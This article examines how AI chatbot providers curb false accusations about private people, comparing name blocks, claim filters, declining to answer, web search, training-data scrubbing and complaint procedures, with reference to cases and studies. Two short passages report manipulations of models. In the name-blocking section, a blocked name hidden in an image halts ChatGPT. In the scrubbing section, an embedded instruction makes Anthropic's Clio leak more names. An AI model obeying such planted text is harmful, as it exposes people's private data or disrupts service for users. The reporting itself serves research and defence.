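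Magnussen and Böhme suggest training models to decline questions about people who aren't famous, or penalising wrong answers about people more heavily than other mistakes. The developer would need no forget set and no personal details from Quennerby, and the training could also protect people who never find out what a chatbot has said about them.

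## Controlling what the model says about a person

A false accusation harms a person when somebody reads it. A provider can therefore protect that person without changing the model's weights, either by blocking the accusation before it reaches the reader or by making the model less likely to write it.

Adding a name to an output filter takes far less work than retraining a model, and removing it is just as easy. OpenAI lifted its block on one name about a week after users drew attention to it. A filter works whether the model learned the false trait or invented it, which matters in cases like Holmen's, where nobody knows which happened. It also leaves the model unchanged, whereas unlearning often damages what a model has learned about other people.

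The earliest known example involves Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. In 2023 he threatened to sue OpenAI and gave it 28 days. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed within that time to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT could no longer write his name.

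### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT also failed on the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same problem, including those of Jonathan Turley, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza and an American television presenter. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT would begin an answer, stop partway, delete the text and display "I'm unable to produce a response." So the model could still write the name, but separate software checked its output for certain strings and ended the conversation when it found one.

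It isn't clear how OpenAI chose the names. Ars Technica and Turley's *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) attributed the list to complaints about false statements. But Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* pointed out that this was largely speculation, since Zittrain had made no complaint and nobody could explain the presenter's inclusion. Legal action doesn't explain the list either. Turley never sued and OpenAI never contacted him, while Mark Walters sued and ChatGPT still wrote his name normally. Scorza had publicly explained how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted, and OpenAI apparently responded by blocking his name.

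The most obvious problem with blocking a name is that it affects everyone who shares it. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. If a provider blocked 10,000 names, each shared by 50 people, the filter would affect half a million people, 490,000 of whom had never asked for it. Techdirt doubts that such blocks can scale, and the volume of delisting requests supports this. Google receives about 47,000 a month. A chatbot company that blocked a new name for each of half as many requests would add 282,000 names to its list a year.

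The person who complained also disappears from useful answers. ChatGPT returned an error for Turley's name for more than a year, and he described the choice as "Capone or Casper, gangster or a ghost". Magnussen and Böhme make the same objection about Bernklau, a journalist whose readers and possible employers may look for his work through a chatbot. The objection is strongest for people who need strangers to find them. Holmen, who has no public profile, loses much less and might well prefer an error message to any biography.

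A block can also make people suspicious. Users guessed that "David Mayer" referred to David Mayer de Rothschild. ZME Science reported that he told The Guardian he had not asked for his name to be removed, and that he blamed conspiracy theories. Others suggested a late theatre historian whom watch lists had confused with a wanted militant using the same name. OpenAI made the guessing worse by first saying that ChatGPT might withhold information to protect people's privacy, and then that a tool had flagged the name by mistake. It declined to say whether a deletion request was involved. An employer who sees an error after typing Torvald Quennerby's name may reasonably wonder what he wanted to hide.

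Yet the block protects him only partly. It didn't apply to OpenAI's API, which other companies use to access its models, so a recruitment program built on the same model could still have produced the accusation. It also seems to have matched exact strings, because ChatGPT would still discuss "David de Rothschild". A chatbot that can't write "Torvald Quennerby" might still accuse "Mr Quennerby" or "the club's treasurer".

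Outsiders can misuse a blocked name too. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. Ars Technica noted that a website owner could use a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from processing a page.

### Bernklau's block and narrower filters

Bernklau first filed a criminal complaint, which failed because no real person could count as the author of Copilot's claims, heise online reported. The data protection official's intervention worked for only a few days, after which Microsoft turned to a filter. Accounts of what it did next conflict. Magnussen and Böhme describe a filter that stopped Copilot from using Bernklau's name at all, but a September 2024 Nieman Lab article described a prepared response that explained the error and made clear that he was not guilty of any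 of the accusations. The article showed an answer that a user in the United States had received the day before. Microsoft may have changed its approach or treated countries differently.

Unlike silence, a prepared correction lets readers who have already seen the accusation learn that it is false, but it also reveals the accusation to everyone else. That is probably acceptable for someone whose case has been on television, but Quennerby is unlikely to want every prospective customer to learn that he was accused of arson.

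A provider could instead block only the combination of his name and the false claim. This would not affect his true biography or answers about his namesakes, unless a namesake really had committed arson. But a filter for the word "arson" would miss "he went to prison after burning down the boathouse", so the provider would need a second model to judge what each answer means. That model would sometimes miss the false claim and sometimes block harmless answers. A filter for arson would also miss a different accusation, such as an invented fraud conviction.

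heise online reported OpenAI's position that a block would affect the whole person and not just the false information. That may have described its tools at the time, but the Hood agreement as Ars Technica described it was about the false statements, so a narrower filter was at least the stated aim.

Techdirt rejects the whole approach and argues that liability should fall on users who publish or act on a chatbot's output without checking it. This makes sense when a journalist prints an invented quotation. It doesn't help Quennerby if an employer believes the accusation and rejects his application without saying why, because he can't know whom to hold liable.

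### Declining to describe unknown people

When a chatbot answers "I have no information about this person" for everyone with a small public record, the answer doesn't reveal who complained. Providers can encourage such answers through training, or more simply with a standing instruction to decline when unsure.

The cost can be small. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult:

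| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

For every 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. The models differ in other ways, so declining to answer more often may not explain the whole change. The newer model was still wrong in more than half of its answers (26 out of 48).

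More recent models can decline to guess very consistently when the task offers that option. In Wang and Song's October 2026 experiment, two of the three models never guessed the details that a text left out. But the instructions offered "cannot determine" as an answer, and the names belonged to famous people. These results therefore don't measure how often the models would guess when asked an open question such as "Who is Torvald Quennerby?", where a model has to produce that answer without being offered it.

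Declining to answer works much better against invented traits than against learned links. Suppose a chatbot answers only when its confidence is above 90%. If it has no facts about Quennerby, its guesses should be spread over many possible lives, each below the threshold, so it declines. If 40 crime stories have taught it to associate Wenna Tarrowby's name with convictions, it may be 95% confident that she is an offender, and it will say so. A model can also be confident about a guess it would make for anybody, such as that they have a LinkedIn account.

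A provider could cover learned links as well by having the chatbot decline questions about everyone who isn't famous, which Magnussen and Böhme suggest as one option. Someone would then have to decide who counts as famous. The refusals would also block correct information along with the errors, and a local candidate, a plumber or a newly published novelist may want strangers to find that information. Turley asks whether there should be a "positive right to be known", but notes that no American precedent establishes one.

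Refusing to write a person's biography doesn't cover indirect tasks either. An employer who pastes in Quennerby's application expects a score, and there is no good reason for the chatbot to withhold it.

### Searching before answering

ChatGPT's false story about Holmen stopped appearing after OpenAI updated the model and connected it to web search. noyb credits the search. When a user asks who somebody is, the chatbot can now retrieve pages about the name and base its answer on them, so it relies less on its weights.

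The timing fits the explanation that search suppressed the murder story, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI also changed the model. Anyone with access to the newer model could have tested this by running it with search turned off. If the story had come back, search must have been suppressing it. Otherwise, the update might have removed the model's tendency to produce the story, or the story might always have been a rare answer.

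Search adds text to the context and leaves the weights as they were. Let $b$ be the rate of false accusations when the chatbot answers from its weights, $e$ the rate when it answers from search results, and $s$ the share of questions for which it searches. Then

$$P(\text{false accusation}) = s\,e + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose a chatbot makes false accusations in $b = 2\%$ of its answers when it doesn't search the web and $e = 0.2\%$ when it does, and it searches for a fraction $s = 0.9$ of questions. With these made-up figures, search lowers the overall rate from 2% to 0.38%, and more than half of the remaining false accusations come from the tenth of questions for which the chatbot didn't search. The rate is still 2% for a copy of the model that runs offline or a program that uses the model without search, because $s$ is zero. The chatbot may also not search when the task is to score an application.

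Searches also find little about private people. When TechCrunch asked the updated ChatGPT about Holmen, it identified him as a songwriter on the second attempt. Since then, news reports about his complaint have put his name next to the murder story on many websites. A search will now find these reports, so Holmen has to rely on the chatbot to report correctly that the story was false.

James Keene's suit against Google over its AI Overviews indicates that a person may have no connection with an accusation until a search box suggests one. The Munich case against Google is a more detailed example, though it concerned two publishing companies. LG München I (2026) records that Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam. The false overviews cited a law firm's warning and, according to the publishers, mixed in information about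 other companies.

With a search error, the provider can at least find the page and correct how the system uses it. Later overviews about the publisher included an explicit warning not to confuse it with the dubious company. Google told the court that a machine-learning revision had removed the disputed text, but it is unclear from this whether the model itself changed or only how the system used the pages.

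### Taking names out of the training text

Before training, developers can also *scrub* the text, which means finding personal names and deleting them or replacing them with a placeholder. If the model never sees a court reporter's name beside a crime, it can't learn to connect the two.

First, the software has to recognise the name. *Named entity recognition* tools have long done this, and language models increasingly do it too. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. "Albanir", for example, is a Brazilian name that resembles Albania. The study put each name into five short texts that could describe either a person or a thing, and compared the results with those for 200 popular American first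 names. The table shows how often some of the models identified the name as a person's.

| Model | Popular names | Ambiguous names, average | Names resembling minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 82% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 78% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 78% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 62% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 57% | 10% |

Even the best model missed or misclassified nearly a fifth of the ambiguous names. When prompted to watch for unusual names and given an example much like the test, it got 93% right. Usernames were harder to detect, and GPT-5-mini found 87% of those belonging to Reddit's 200 most active accounts but only 37% of more than 4,000 that look like ordinary hyphenated phrases.

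The test was meant to be difficult, and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of the names that models often got wrong. Newer models will probably do better, since later generations in the study generally did. The researchers used two-sentence texts, so the figures don't measure what would happen to a whole training collection. Longer documents might help by giving more clues that a name belongs to a person, but they can also contain misleading instructions. When Pham and colleagues added a request to keep an unusual term intact, Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations without private details, let through 18.2% of ambiguous names instead of 3.9%.

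Small error rates add up when a name occurs several times. If a scrubber has an 82% chance of catching each mention, independently of the others, it removes all ten mentions of a name only 14% of the time. In practice the errors aren't independent. The scrubber will miss some names nearly every time and others hardly ever, so people with unusual names would get less protection than people with common names like Williams.

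Even perfect scrubbing would create a problem, because it would remove true information about a person. In an article carried by Nieman Lab, Simon Thorne argued that a permanent fix for Bernklau would require removing Bernklau's name as the author of his articles. Those bylines are also the evidence that he is a journalist. Without them, a model might recognise his name from other text but have no true profession to connect it with, which makes invention more likely. Imperfect scrubbing could be worse if it removed his name from tidy bylines but missed it in a garbled copy of a court story.

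Deleting every name would also remove historical figures such as Marie Curie, so a developer would have to scrub selectively. Magnussen and Böhme note that software has trouble telling even a private phone number from a business one, and that scrubbing leaves some personal data behind while making the model less useful. They also cite Paudel and colleagues, who found that language models asked to obscure private information sometimes replace it with plausible fabrications. If a scrubber replaced a defendant's name with "Torvald Quennerby" because it was a plausible Norwegian name, it would add the false association to the training text.

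### Speed, reach and side effects

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | Fast | One service; exact name, whatever the claim | Silences namesakes, hides true information, attracts suspicion | Yes, by typing the name, but only for that service |
| Filter on the false claim | Fast once someone has reported the claim | One service; misses rewordings and new accusations | Few, apart from wrongly stopped answers | Partly, by repeated questions |
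| Declining when unsure | Immediate with an instruction, slower with training | Everyone the model doesn't recognise; weak against learned links | Fewer correct answers about little-known people | Partly, by repeated questions |
| Search before answering | Fast where the service already has search | Only answers for which the chatbot searches | Misread or false pages, including reports of the accusation | Partly, because the reader can check cited pages |
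| Scrubbing | Only with the next model | Every use of that model, including copies | Loses true facts, protects unusual names less | Hardly, unless the developer publishes its training text |

Combining measures can cover some of the gaps. A chatbot could search for Quennerby, decline to answer if it finds no reliable page about him, and filter any answer for the accusation he reported. The API and downloaded copies would still need their own protection.

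### What a person gets after reporting a false statement

OpenAI has had a request form since 2023, when Italy's data protection authority demanded one. In an early version, OpenAI asked for the prompts that produced the output and clear evidence that the model had knowledge of the person. People can provide this if the model has learned a link that keeps producing the same claim, but it is much harder if they have one screenshot and the next attempt produces a different story. OpenAI's European privacy policy has also allowed people to request a correction, with the warning that this may be technically impossible and that OpenAI may remove them from ChatGPT's output instead. That matches OpenAI's reply to noyb about the wrong date of birth.

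In its 2025 privacy policy, Anthropic promised to make a reasonable effort to correct false personal data in its models' answers but cautioned that correction might not be feasible. That year, Google told users in the privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot that some countries' laws allowed them to ask for such corrections. Neither company committed to changing its models' weights. Bernklau's case is the best guide to what a complaint to Microsoft can achieve. He got only a temporary result, and he needed a public authority's help to get it.

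The Munich judgment describes how Google handled one complaint about an AI Overview. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and also emailed the letter. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

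In court, Google argued that neither the letter nor the form had shown an obvious violation of the law, because the publishers hadn't explained why the statements were false. It would not accept without proof that the publishers had no connection with the dubious companies. Quennerby would face the same difficulty, since proving that he has never committed arson is much harder than showing that a particular article is wrong. A police certificate might help in countries that issue one, but he would have to send a company more personal data to have a false sentence removed.

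Google also argued that there was no danger of repetition because the disputed text no longer appeared. The court still granted most of the order on 28 May, just under four months after the letter, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

Someone who relies on a form has no such backing and can check the result only by asking the chatbot again. One harmless answer proves very little, so the person would have to repeat a careful audit of hundreds of questions after each update. The provider could run these checks much more easily. It could tell Quennerby which measure it had applied, whether the measure covers the API, and how many false answers the same set of prompts produced before and after the change.
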